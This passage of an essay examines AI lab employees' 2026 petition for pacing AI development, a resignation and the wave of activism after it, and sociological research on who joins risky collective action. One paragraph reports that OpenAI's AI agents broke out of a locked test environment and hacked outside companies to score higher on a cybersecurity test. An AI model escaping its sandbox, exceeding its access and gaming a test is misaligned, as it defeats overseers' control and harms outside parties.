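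The share of signatories who stayed anonymous is a somewhat better indicator of fear, since these people agreed with the text and still hid their names. Google's share stands out at 35%. The reports of company endorsements mention only OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google's employees may have been less sure how their employer would react. But this explanation fits Meta poorly. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* recounts that Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival labs for talk that was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the day Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the petition. Yet only 18% of Meta's signatories were anonymous, a smaller share than at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed. With 62 signers at Meta, this difference could easily be chance. The most nervous Meta employees also may not have signed at all, in which case the low share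 would understate the fear there.

### Signing with the employer's approval

Prominent signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Mark Chen, its chief research officer; Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic; and Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The petition's site displayed names like these first, so an undecided employee who opened the page would probably see a leader of their own company before a colleague.

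A company would find it awkward to punish employees for signing a petition that its own chief scientist had signed, and even more so after endorsing it. Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI said it believed the world would at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to the necessary work. By the end of launch day, the expected harm from signing must have been close to zero for employees of these two companies.

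All four current OpenAI employees who signed Right to Warn in 2024 were anonymous. Two years later, 272 of the 330 OpenAI signatories of Pacing the Frontier gave their names. The company's approval does not fully explain this change, because Right to Warn criticized AI companies, OpenAI above all, while Pacing the Frontier did not accuse any employer.

It is also hard to say how many people the approval persuaded. Bloomberg had reported that the letter was circulating before it appeared, and it isn't known which executives' names the early signers could see beforehand. The count reached 1,224 within a day after launch day, and by 2 August the programmer and blogger Simon Willison was quoting a total of 1,324. About 86% of those people had signed during the private phase or on launch day, when the endorsements were only hours old. If fear of the employer had been the main thing holding people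 back, the endorsements should have brought in many new signatures, but only 190 more people joined in the following days. The organisers may have already reached most of those who were inclined to sign, and others may have thought that one more name would add little.

Because the companies supported the letter, critics objected that the signatories were asking Washington for something their bosses could do themselves. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive. Other critics suspected that big labs wanted rules that would keep smaller competitors out, a charge that The Next Web describes as unproven. A commenter on thezvi's post argued that an employee letter works when it puts pressure on management, as the 2023 letter at OpenAI did, whereas this one addressed a government that was unlikely to listen.

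Statements by two signatories address Sinofsky's objection. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor was willing to stop alone, and Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Google and OpenAI staff had faced the same problem in February, and it best explains why employees of competing companies signed one petition instead of each petitioning their own managers. But it does not fully answer the objection, because a lab can stop for a while without waiting for its rivals. Altman said that a security incident in July had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training.

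Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google, wrote that he signed the statement because he agreed with it and that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) suspected that some critics looked for hidden motives because it would be disturbing if so many insiders meant what they said. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, gave a more strategic reason. He thought the statement would help establish common knowledge, meaning that people would know that others shared the concern and that those others knew it too. He also wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

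Schulman's reason is still valid even if signing carried no risk. With a list of 867 names, a worried engineer at Meta can see which colleagues, and which people at Google or Anthropic, share at least some of the worry. The list doesn't show who would act against an employer's wishes, but it gives the organiser of a riskier action many people to talk to.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On Tuesday 8 September, six weeks after the petition, Jacob Coxon, one of the petition's named signatories, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. His public posts went much further than the petition. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that he accused OpenAI and Anthropic by name of acting irresponsibly and of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

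Some of his colleagues had evidently been saying similar things to one another for a while. An Anthropic employee wrote in a staff chat that "Jacob took the group chat public" and called this a good thing. According to a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times, researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google also discussed his posts. A dozen employees across the companies said that many of them met in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners to organise efforts to raise awareness of the risks. Some joked about being in too many private safety chats, and having signed too many open letters, to keep track of them all.

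Others spoke publicly within days. On the day Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted in support of him. According to The Irish Times, Hubinger put the odds of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that companies needed to slow down. On the Friday, Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all". Employees' testimonies also appeared on the website frominside.ai. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff that Thursday and encouraged people staying in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage.

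Six people told the reporters that some employees were also directly urging executives to pause development until the technology had proper safeguards. This request was bolder than the July petition because it concerned what the employees' own companies should do now. Unlike the petition, it was also an internal report in the sense used here.

### Did Coxon cause the wave?

The order of events suggests that Coxon prompted others to speak, and there is direct evidence in the case of Hubinger, who wrote in support of him. The reporters also concluded that others had followed Coxon's example. Connor Leahy, the US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, described "a bit of a dam break" after a long period in which people feared seeming too alarmist. If he is right, the events fit a threshold model, in which each person waits until enough others have acted.

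But several employees had spoken publicly before Coxon resigned. On the Sunday before his resignation, Pachocki wrote that the idea of racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has absorbed how serious the stakes are. In July Gao had written on the petition's site about a "deadly race" that humanity might not survive, and Edwards-Appell had used the word "suicidal". Hubinger, Steele and Kirsch had all signed the petition under their own names too. Coxon may have affected when they spoke and how bluntly, but they were already willing to be identified with the cause. Reporters also paid more attention after his resignation, so in September they covered statements that might have gone unnoticed in August.

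Earlier, on 21 July, OpenAI had disclosed an incident that affected many of the same people, including Coxon. Its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nine people told the New York Times that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had gathered afterwards to discuss what to do, and that many agreed AI was being built too fast. Coxon said such incidents had increased his concern. He described his decision as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" until "it kind of snapped".

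The hack came a week before Pacing the Frontier, so it probably influenced the petition. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called the hack "a clear and undeniable warning sign" in a comment on the petition's site. But the petition's argument about automated research follows Anthropic's warning of early June. In that warning, the company called for a globally coordinated way to pause and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its code. Most commenters wrote about competition and the speed of progress and didn't mention the hack. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, guessed that many signers felt "a general sense of uneasiness" with several sources. That seems more plausible than any single trigger, and it would explain why over a thousand people were ready to sign so soon after the hack was disclosed.

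It is just as hard to tell how much the employees influenced their executives. During the week of Coxon's resignation, Altman told OpenAI staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. That Saturday, four days after the resignation, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for companies to slow how fast they improve their models. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, also supported the call. A reader who knew only this sequence might credit the staff with persuading the executives.

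But both companies had been moving in this direction since the summer. Anthropic had asked for a pause mechanism in June, and Altman said in July that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. Neither executive gave the staff what they had reportedly asked for. The employees wanted development to pause until safeguards were in place, while Altman offered to slow down if competitors did the same. That condition is difficult to meet. The Irish Times reports that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to pause, that OpenAI and Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public within a year, and that Chinese start-ups might catch up. The appeals may have affected the timing and urgency of what the executives said, but there is no good evidence that they changed anyone's position.

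### October and November

By 2 October Curi was describing a "grassroots rebellion" led by elite researchers. The phrase suits September's group chats and dinners better than the July petition, which OpenAI helped to word and a chief executive signed. Some of the signatories were now in open conflict with their employers. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that month had all signed the petition by name, but so had 269 of their colleagues, so signing it is unlikely to explain the dismissals.

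In November, concerned employees were arguing about whether to resign in protest or stay and fight. Astral Codex Ten, which was in contact with organisers on both sides, reported that those who planned to stay were increasingly interested in labour organisation. This would let them make demands of a company without first getting its executives' signatures.

Relations inside the labs had worsened by then. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026), published on 24 November, summarised an Axios report based on more than two dozen interviews. Rank-and-file employees of both companies feared that the AI systems in use internally were becoming too powerful ever to release safely, and had begun to suspect that their leaders cared too much about winning the race. All the sources were anonymous, so it is impossible to tell how many employees felt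 this way or whether the petition's signers were among them. Some researchers believed that people would always be able to outsmart and control AI, however powerful it became, while others wanted companies to halt all training of new models.

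## Do social ties predict who joins?

In other movements, people with close friends in a risky campaign have usually been more likely to join it. It is unknown whether this holds at AI labs, because no one has compared the employees who joined these groups with those who didn't. Sociologists have made such comparisons for several older movements, and the most influential one is about Freedom Summer.

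### The students who withdrew from Freedom Summer

In 1964 civil rights groups recruited hundreds of students, most of them white northerners, to spend the summer in Mississippi registering Black voters and teaching. In June, while some volunteers were still training in Ohio, Klansmen murdered three civil rights workers. About a quarter of the accepted applicants never went.

Doug McAdam later found the application forms in an archive. In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), he compared 720 applicants who went to Mississippi with 239 who withdrew before going.

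This is a strong design because the two groups started out so alike. Everyone in them had applied to the project and been accepted. Comparing the volunteers with ordinary students would mostly have confirmed that the volunteers cared more about civil rights. The forms also date from before the summer. In later interviews, people who went might have remembered more encouragement from their friends than they got.

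On the forms, applicants explained why they wanted to go and listed the organisations they belonged to and any earlier civil rights work. They also named at least ten people whom they wanted the organisers to keep informed about their summer. McAdam used these names as a rough measure of friendships. He counted a strong tie between two applicants if one named the other, and a weak tie if both named the same third person.

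The volunteers and the no-shows differed little in their attitudes. McAdam wrote in his 1988 book that the volunteers "were not appreciably more committed" than the no-shows (quoted in Milan 2017, *Activism and social linkages*). But the volunteers belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work, and had stronger and more extensive ties to other people who were going. McAdam concluded that attitudes dispose people to act, while their social connections put them in a position to do so.

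Conviction may still matter. Hardly anyone indifferent to civil rights would have applied to spend a summer in Mississippi, so the applicants varied too little in their convictions for the comparison to detect much of an effect. Because the study compared only applicants, it also can't explain why these students applied when most others did not. Friends weren't essential, since about a third of the volunteers had no such network.

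### When a friend makes no difference

McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen returned to the same applicants in *Specifying the Relationship between Social Ties and Activism* (1993). They objected that researchers counted people's ties to activists and ignored their other ties. A student might have a roommate who was going to Mississippi, a girlfriend who wasn't, and parents who were terrified. Counting only the roommate would make the student look easier to recruit than he was.

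McAdam and Paulsen argued that recruitment is most likely to succeed under four conditions:

1. Someone tries to recruit the person.
2. The person connects taking part with an identity they value, such as being a good Christian.
3. The people who normally sustain that identity agree with the connection.
4. Nobody on whom the person's other important identities depend is strongly opposed.

To test this, they combined the application forms with questionnaires McAdam later collected from 212 volunteers and 118 no-shows. When they considered the influences together, neither a strong tie to another volunteer nor membership of organisations by itself predicted who went. The applicants most likely to go identified strongly with a particular community and had friends or organisations that reinforced this identity.

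The result mostly qualifies the 1986 finding. Volunteers did have more friends in the project, but much of the friends' apparent effect depended on what the applicant already wanted to be. The newer evidence is weaker in one respect, because respondents filled in the questionnaires roughly twenty years after the event. A volunteer who was proud of having gone may by then have forgotten a relative's objections.

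Two friends of the same safety researcher at a lab could easily influence her in opposite directions. One might tell her that someone who joined the company to make AI safe ought to sign a memo to the board. The other, a scientist she admires, might tell her that serious researchers settle such questions with better experiments. A study that recorded only her friendship with the first might well predict, wrongly, that she would sign.

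### Most sympathisers drop out before the end

McAdam's applicants were already close to taking part. In *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers* (1987), Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema studied the whole process of becoming a participant. They interviewed just over a hundred residents of a community near Amsterdam before and after a 1983 demonstration in The Hague, where about half a million people protested against the deployment of American cruise missiles.

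| Step | Share of those at the previous step | Approximate share of all residents |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathised with the cause | three-quarters | 75% |
| Were the target of an attempt to mobilise them | three-quarters | 56% |
| Became motivated to go | one in six | 9% |
| Went | one in three | 3% |

The last column is approximate because it multiplies rounded fractions, and the bottom row represents only a handful of people because the sample is so small. The general picture is still useful because it shows that most residents who stayed at home agreed with the protesters, and that many of them had never been the target of any effort to get them to The Hague.

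Klandermans and Oegema argued that different steps towards joining a protest need different explanations. A friend may persuade someone that missiles are dangerous, tell them about a demonstration, convince them to go, or offer them a lift. These are all effects of a social tie, but an organiser with too few sympathisers has a different problem from one whose sympathisers have no transport.

About 3% of OpenAI's staff signed the Pacing the Frontier petition in July 2026. Nobody knows at which step of recruitment the other 97% dropped out. In a secret coalition, the second step, being asked, probably excludes the most people, because the organisers deliberately ask very few. For example, Ilya Sutskever's 2023 memo to OpenAI's board cited colleagues he never thought to approach, so their absence from the group doesn't show whether they would have joined.

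### Leipzig, Nicaragua and Denmark

In autumn 1989, East Germans began demonstrating in Leipzig without knowing whether the police would shoot. Opp and Gern (1993), in *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation*, analysed a representative survey of the city's population and found that people whose friends were critical of the regime were more likely to have demonstrated. The only personal incentive with a clear effect was political discontent, weighted by how much influence respondents thought they had. Researchers questioned 1,300 residents a year after the protests and also interviewed 209 members of opposition groups, according to *Why did the East Germans rebel?*, a review of a later book on the same survey.

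Nobody directed the crowds. Discontented people went to the city centre on Monday evenings because they expected to find others there. Those who did recruit mostly persuaded friends, relatives or colleagues to come along. An employee at an AI lab can similarly see how many people have signed a public petition, but can't see how many have signed a confidential memo.

Researchers conducted the Leipzig survey after the regime had fallen, when having marched against it was something to be proud of. Some respondents may have exaggerated their own part in the protests, or remembered their friends as more critical of the regime than they were. McAdam's forms don't have this weakness.

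Nepstad and Smith (1999), in *Rethinking Recruitment to High-Risk/Cost Activism*, tested McAdam's model on Nicaragua Exchange, an American organisation that sent volunteers to help with harvests in Nicaragua during the war between its government and the US-backed Contras. Personal ties again proved important. But they found reason to doubt the model's claims that organisations do something for recruitment that personal ties don't, and that people need to be free of commitments such as a family or a full-time job. They thought McAdam had underestimated people's ability to get around obstacles.

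This criticism matters for labs because an engineer with a mortgage and two children may still join something risky. Having children makes it harder, but someone determined enough can save money first, talk to a lawyer, or line up another job.

The Danish refugee survey is harder to reconcile with McAdam. Gundelach and Toubøl found that networks strongly influenced how much people took part in low-risk activities such as petitions. Past activism was among the main predictors of taking part in risky activities, but networks were not. Earlier researchers had expected nearly the opposite. They thought people might sign a petition without knowing anyone in the movement but would rarely do anything dangerous without strong ties.

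The results may conflict because friends have their influence early. Gundelach and Toubøl describe McAdam's view that someone already involved invites a newcomer to do something safe, and that the newcomer gradually becomes an activist who sees risk differently. A statistical model that includes past activism would then attribute to that activism some of the influence friends had years before. The results may also conflict because a survey run through Facebook contained too few isolated people. Either explanation could be right, and the AI lab cases don't show which.

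Gundelach and Toubøl also discuss "moral shocks", sudden events that move people to act whether or not they know any activists. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its agents had hacked other companies may have been one. If employees in unconnected teams reacted to the same news, they would appear on the same lists without having recruited one another.

### What a friend actually does

Social ties can affect recruitment in several ways, though researchers often treat them as a single cause. Passy (2001) distinguishes three functions of networks: they shape people's views over time, connect sympathisers with an opportunity to act, and influence the decision to take part. An old friend from graduate school may have convinced an engineer that AI is dangerous, while a colleague she met last month shows her a draft letter. A count of her activist friends would include both people without showing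 which role each played.

The simplest way social ties draw people in is through a direct request. Walgrave and Wouters (2014), in *The missing link in the diffusion of protest*, contrast this with imitation, in which people copy what those around them do. They argue that networks often recruit through explicit requests, and that people agree because they value their relationship with the person asking. This would make a private message from a friend more effective than a public appeal with the same wording. It also means some people join without being especially convinced.

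People also need to trust whoever asks them to do something dangerous. *I've Got the Light of Freedom*, Charles Payne's history of civil rights organising in Mississippi, describes local people who understood the consequences of joining and paid close attention to the character of the person asking. Matt Suarez, an organiser with the Congress of Racial Equality, recalled that people in the town of Canton saw through many of the outsiders who came there. A lab employee has to trust both a colleague's judgement about the evidence and their ability to keep quiet, and the colleague who best understands a safety test may be bad at keeping secrets.

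Friends also share information. An employee has to hear about a memo before she can sign it, and a friend on another team may know whether the problem is real, who else is worried, and which manager would react badly. Unlike trust, information can spread between people who barely know each other. Acquaintances may even be better sources than close friends, who tend to know the same things she does.

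Obligation also works differently, because it can make someone act against their own assessment of the risk. An engineer who thinks a joint complaint will probably fail may still sign it, without changing her mind about its chances, if her closest collaborator is going to sign regardless and she doesn't want him to face the consequences alone.

Social ties can also keep people out. Applicants to Freedom Summer who were under 21 needed a parent's permission, so their parents could stop them from joining. During OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023, according to press reports, Greg Brockman's wife, Anna, tearfully pleaded with Sutskever to change his mind. Sutskever, who had officiated at the couple's wedding, soon changed sides. He later said he did so because of the danger to the company, so it is uncertain how much the friendship contributed.

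Organisers can replace some of these mechanisms more easily than others. If the main obstacle is that nobody asks, a well-run website can reach thousands of strangers. Checking employment and hiding signers' names can substitute for some of the trust that strangers lack. But neither the website nor these safeguards create the obligation people feel towards a friend. This may be why organisers have collected hundreds of names for petitions that disclose nothing, while the known groups behind riskier actions have been small. However, the difference in risk would produce the same pattern even if friendship played no part.

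### Ties inside and between AI labs

All of the studies above concern movements outside the workplace, so they apply to labs only by analogy. There is less research on professionals. *Differential Participation in Professional Activism* (2014), a study of lawyers who brought court challenges for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, criticises scholars for treating professionals as a homogeneous group with a secondary role in movements. Unlike these lawyers, who were doing their ordinary job when they went to court, an AI researcher who reports her employer to a regulator is acting outside hers.

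Safety teams are the most obvious place for social ties to matter, but their effect is also hardest to isolate there. Members work together for years and see the same test results, and many chose the field because they were already worried. Two members may sign the same letter because one persuaded the other, because they both saw the same alarming result, or because the team hired people with similar views.

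Some employees of different AI labs used to work together. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and people have kept moving between labs since. For example, at least three of the seven named signatories of the 2024 Right to Warn letter have worked at two of the labs.

An employee can in some ways talk more safely to a friend at a rival company. He doesn't report to her managers, and his employer has no reason to protect hers. However, she may breach her confidentiality agreement by showing him an internal test result, and he may not be able to tell whether she has interpreted it correctly. Friendships across companies should therefore be more useful for recruiting people to support a general statement than to help disclose internal information. The private chats and dinners that brought together employees of several labs in September 2026 fit this expectation, since what is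 publicly known about them concerns the pace of AI development in general.

Many safety researchers also know one another through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good and has long prioritized AI risk. They meet at its conferences, read the same forums and share houses, often before they join a lab. McAdam and Paulsen's third condition might be easy to meet in these circles, because friends there will support the idea that a good person takes AI risk seriously.

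People who worry about AI may disagree about what a lab employee who shares their worry should do. She may decide to stay at the lab, keep her managers' confidence and influence decisions quietly. If her friends respect her for doing so, the community that made her worry about AI may also discourage her from joining a public complaint. Nobody has published a count of how many signatories of the various letters belong to this community.

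Managers can discourage employees from joining without threatening anyone. An employee who respects her manager may believe him when he says that the board already knows about the problem. She may also worry about her team. If Beth Barnes is right that labs can make life harder for a critic's collaborators, working closely with colleagues may make an employee more willing to sign, because they could sign with her, but also less willing, because her signing could hurt them. Outsiders can't tell which effect is usually stronger.

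Not all the documented cases look like recruitment among friends. Sutskever first approached a director he rarely dealt with, and Daniel Kokotajlo's circle formed partly from people who contacted him. Some of those people may already have been his friends, but nobody has said how many.

### What a list of signatories leaves out

Connections among people who signed the same letter are easy to find. Five former OpenAI employees openly signed Right to Warn, and two of them, Jacob Hilton and Carroll Wainwright, had co-written OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a language model trained with human feedback. They made up 10% of the paper's twenty authors. By comparison, the five named signatories made up less than 1% of the people who could have signed, since OpenAI had about 790 employees in late 2023 and more people had worked there over the years.

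The comparison is unfair because this paper came to attention through its two signatories, Hilton and Wainwright. Many other OpenAI papers had no named signatory among their authors. The eighteen other InstructGPT authors also had a tie to Hilton and Wainwright, and none of them signed under their own name. Measuring whether co-authorship matters would require choosing papers without looking at the list of signatories, then counting both the authors who signed and those who did not.

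Whether social ties predict signing depends on how common they are among non-signers as well as signers. Suppose 20 of a lab's 1,000 employees sign a complaint, and 15 of the signers (75%) have a close friend who also signed. If 735 of the 980 non-signers (also 75%) have such a friend, the tie doesn't predict signing. If only 98 non-signers do, the chance of signing is about 13% for employees with a close friend who signed (15 of 113) and about 0.6% for everyone else (5 of 887).

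Even the second result would not prove that friends recruited anyone. People choose friends who share their views, and colleagues may become friends because they signed together. A useful study would have to record ties and concerns before anyone circulated the letter, and compare people who were similarly worried and informed about the problem.

The best comparison group would resemble McAdam's no-shows. It would consist of employees who told an organiser that they supported the complaint, or even agreed to sign it, but then did not sign. Some of the lawyer Lawrence Lessig's clients nearly fit this description, since several apparently had not signed Right to Warn. Lessig can't give a sociologist their names, but a researcher could ask him to pass on an invitation to a confidential interview.

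Researchers rarely have data comparing participants with non-participants, even for ordinary protests. *The Mobilization Dropout Race* (2017), a study of a national climate demonstration, attributes this mainly to the difficulty of organising surveys before and after the event. Such surveys have been somewhat easier to run at universities. *Predicting the Onset, Evolution, and Postgraduate Impact of College Activism* (2022) used six years of survey data from one class of students before, during and after college, along with two rounds of interviews. A similar panel of new AI researchers could record their friendships and opinions before the next controversy.

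A researcher could do an easier study now by listing everyone who wrote the labs' papers in a fixed period, mapping their co-authorships, and checking whether co-authors of the named signatories of Pacing the Frontier were more likely to sign than other authors who did similar work. But the researcher would have to count most of the anonymous signatories as non-signers. If having friends on the list made people more willing to give their names, this error would exaggerate the effect of friendship. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the petition, so the results might not apply to a complaint that either company opposed.

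The records needed to study who joins a risky complaint would endanger the people named in them. A hostile manager could use them to see who was worried, whom they trusted and who had nearly signed, and a court could order their release, as the private messages in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI illustrate. The organisers of We Will Not Be Divided, the February 2026 letter on military AI, were right to delete their data on anonymous signers, even though researchers can now never find out how those people came to sign.

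## Do identity and expected success predict who joins?

Social psychologists have studied for decades why some people agree to join a collective effort, such as signing a letter. They mostly point to how people feel about the problem, which groups they identify with, and whether they think acting will work. They have studied students, farmers, women, ethnic minorities and many others, but apparently not employees of AI labs, so their findings apply here only by analogy. The nearest thing to direct evidence from the labs is 70 comments by people who signed the Pacing the Frontier petition.

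### The social identity model

Anger, calculation and group loyalty long served as rival explanations of protest. Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008), in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, combined them into one model with three motives:

1. Injustice: people believe that others are treating their group unfairly, and often feel angry about it.
2. Efficacy: they believe that the group can solve the problem by acting together.
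3. Identity: they think of themselves as members of the group and feel attached to it.

Efficacy here refers to what the group can achieve, not what one member can achieve alone. An engineer may be sure that 500 colleagues could stop a launch but also sure that her own signature would make no difference. Identifying with the group can overcome this free-rider problem, because someone who thinks as a member of a group asks what "we" should do.

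In the model, identity motivates people directly and also strengthens the other two motives, since people who identify with a group are quicker to resent unfair treatment of it and more confident of its strength. The kind of identity also matters. A woman may identify with women in general or with the feminist movement, and psychologists call the second a politicised identity because it includes the idea of a struggle. At a lab, the equivalent might be seeing oneself as part of an effort to make the labs change course, rather than only as an AI researcher.

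### How well the motives predict action

To test the model, van Zomeren and colleagues carried out a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier studies. The average correlation with collective action was 0.35 for injustice (65 independent samples), 0.34 for efficacy (53 samples) and 0.38 for identity (64 samples). A correlation of 0 would mean that the motive didn't predict action at all, and 1 that it predicted action perfectly. Each motive by itself accounts for between 12% and 14% of the differences between people in collective action, a share calculated by squaring the correlation.

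*Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model* (Agostini and van Zomeren, 2021) pooled 1,235 effects from 403 samples, with 123,707 participants. It added morality as a fourth motive, which includes moral conviction, the sense that an issue is a matter of right and wrong rather than taste. The online supplement, *Coding Western vs. non-Western*, separates studies of what people did from studies of what they supported or intended to do.

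| Motive | 2008, all measures | 2008, behaviour only | 2021, support and intentions | 2021, behaviour only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injustice | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Efficacy | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Identity | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Morality | not included | not included | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The behaviour columns are the most relevant to recruitment, and most of their figures are much lower than those for intentions. Injustice accounts for about 15% of the differences in what people say they would do, but only about 6% of the differences in what they do. Even the behaviour figures often rely on respondents' reports of their own past actions. Morality is the only motive that predicts behaviour as well as it predicts intentions, but this result rests on just ten effects and may change with more data.

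Van Zomeren and colleagues estimated how identity leads to action, using 27 samples (3,084 people in total) in which researchers had measured all three of the original motives. Identity's direct path to action had a strength of 0.21. The path through injustice was 0.26 × 0.28, or about 0.07, and the path through efficacy was 0.19 × 0.28, or about 0.05. Together these come to roughly 0.34, which matches the plain correlation between identity and action in the same samples. On this estimate, more than a third of the association comes from identity making people feel more wronged and more hopeful that action will succeed.

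Measures of felt injustice, such as anger, correlated with action at 0.49, compared with 0.34 for measures of merely perceiving unfairness. An engineer who has concluded that a safety test was inadequate may therefore be less likely to join than a colleague who is angry about it, even if the engineer understands the test better. Politicised identities also predicted action better than other identities, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.34.

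Adding morality to the 2021 models did little to improve their predictions, since the motives together accounted for about 27% of the differences in action with or without it. But morality helped explain the other motives. People with strong moral views on an issue also tended to feel more wronged, identify more with those fighting over it, and expect action to achieve more.

Most of the older studies were about disadvantaged groups defending their own interests, which is not the position of well-paid researchers who warn about dangers to the public. Agostini and van Zomeren found that all four motives also predicted action among people from advantaged groups who were supporting disadvantaged ones. This is probably their most useful finding for labs because it is closer to an AI employee's situation, although the public at risk from AI includes the employee.

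### Why these figures may not carry over

Most of the studies asked people about their motives and their actions at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether people joined because they identified with a group or came to identify with it by joining. Only 30 of the 820 effects in the 2021 analysis allowed a causal interpretation, according to the supplement.

Van Zomeren and colleagues argued in 2008 that this was not a serious problem, because studies that could show causation had found effects of about the same size as studies that could not. Their argument is convincing for injustice and efficacy. It is less convincing for identity, where the correlation was 0.30 in the causal studies and 0.41 in the others. The difference could be chance, but it is in the direction we would expect if joining a group strengthens people's attachment to it. The 2021 analysis found no such gap, though it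 included only six causal effects for identity.

The research also comes mostly from democracies, where the authorities seldom punish activists severely, a limitation that *Resistance in Repressive Contexts* (2021) criticizes. An employee who takes evidence to a regulator may lose her job, a risk that people don't face when they tell a psychologist they would sign a petition. The motives probably predict who signs a public statement better than who joins a confidential complaint.

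### Fairness, loyalty and the employer

Whistleblowing complicates the model, because an employee may identify strongly with the organisation she would be reporting. In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (2013), Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young reasoned that reporting someone serves fairness but can look disloyal.

In the first study, people who valued fairness more than loyalty were more willing to report unethical behaviour. The researchers then influenced participants to endorse one value or the other, and those who endorsed fairness became more willing to report. In another study, people who remembered reporting something tended to cite fairness as their reason, while those who remembered keeping quiet tended to cite loyalty. The researchers also repeated the experiment in an online marketplace, where participants could actually report someone, and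 encouraging fairness led to more reports.

These experiments are stronger evidence of causation than most of the research on protest, because the researchers changed the motive directly. But their participants had little to lose, since reporting a stranger online doesn't put a career or a friendship at risk. The experiments therefore show that the two values matter, but not how much they matter when the stakes are high.

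Loyalty can also lead people to speak up. The economist Albert Hirschman thought that loyal members of an organisation would be slower to leave and more inclined to complain, because they want it to recover. The corporate whistleblowers in Near and Miceli's review mostly fit this description. An employee who identifies with her lab has a good reason to report a problem internally, where the company can still fix it, and a reason not to go to a journalist, because she would feel the embarrassment herself. If this is right, the employees who believe most strongly in a lab should be easy to recruit for a memo to the board but hard to recruit for a leak to the press.

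Identification can discourage internal reports as well. Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell (2010) surveyed employees about unethical acts that would benefit their employer, such as hiding negative information about a product from customers. Employees who identified strongly with the company were more willing to do such things only if they also believed strongly in returning favours. A researcher whose lab hired him early and made him rich may feel he owes the lab the benefit of the doubt.

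It is often unclear what employees at AI labs are loyal to. Many safety researchers joined for a mission and might have joined another organisation that shared it. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote in a comment on the Pacing the Frontier site that he had dedicated his career to AI safety because he thought the technology could go very well or very badly. Someone like this can break with an employer without feeling disloyal. Other employees see no conflict between the mission and their employer. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI began his comment with the company's statement that humans should stay in control of AI development, and added that he strongly agreed.

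Loyalty to a mission doesn't settle what to do, though, as Ilya Sutskever's change of sides over Sam Altman's dismissal showed.

### Speaking out or keeping influence

Employees who share a mission disagree about whether it obliges them to speak publicly.

Supporters of speaking out point out that labs justify dangerous work partly by their safety research. If safety researchers appear in public only to describe promising techniques, listeners will conclude that the experts have the risks under control. A researcher who privately thinks the race is reckless is then helping to mislead people, even if everything she says is true. Supporters also believe that much of the fear inside labs comes from people staying quiet because everyone else does, and that a few frank colleagues could change that. If a company punished those colleagues for speaking out, the public would learn something important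 about the company.

Wiblin wants staff to object "loudly and clearly", and sometimes to resign and explain why. He thinks this is becoming more urgent because AI is developing so fast that governments often won't have time to act.

Employees who prefer to stay quiet in public answer that publicity is a poor way to change a lab. Most safety researchers are unknown outside their field, and the colleagues who build the models don't follow what they say on podcasts. A memo or a post in a company-wide channel will reach those colleagues with less risk. If researchers embarrass the company, executives may see all safety staff as troublemakers and stop listening to them. These employees also see a lab as a bureaucracy whose parts have little to do with one another, so they think a nervous press office is little evidence of whether the people who train the models would adopt a safer method. They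 doubt that mass resignations would help much, since a lab could present other employees' work as safety research.

People who favour discretion and people who favour speaking out both make claims about influence that outsiders can't check. The case for discretion is strongest when an employee can name a decision that she has changed or could soon change. Otherwise, she can use it to justify silence indefinitely, because there will always be a future decision she might influence by staying in favour. The case for speaking out has a similar weakness, because people can claim that a frank statement shifted opinion without showing whose opinion changed.

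Discretion is also a much weaker reason to avoid internal reports than public ones. A researcher who refuses to sign an open letter because she wants to keep her managers' trust could still join ten colleagues in a private memo to the board. Organisers who take her refusal as a sign of indifference may overlook someone who would join a less public action.

### The comments on Pacing the Frontier

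By the end of launch day, 1,134 people had signed Pacing the Frontier. Seventy of them left public comments, all of which are preserved in akrolsmir's copy of the site. These comments are a small sample of what signatories were willing to say about their reasons.

In the table, a comment counts under a heading only if it contains an explicit statement of that kind, and it can count under several headings or none.

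| What the comment contains | Comments | Share of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| The word "race" or "racing", or a form of "compete" | 18 | 26% |
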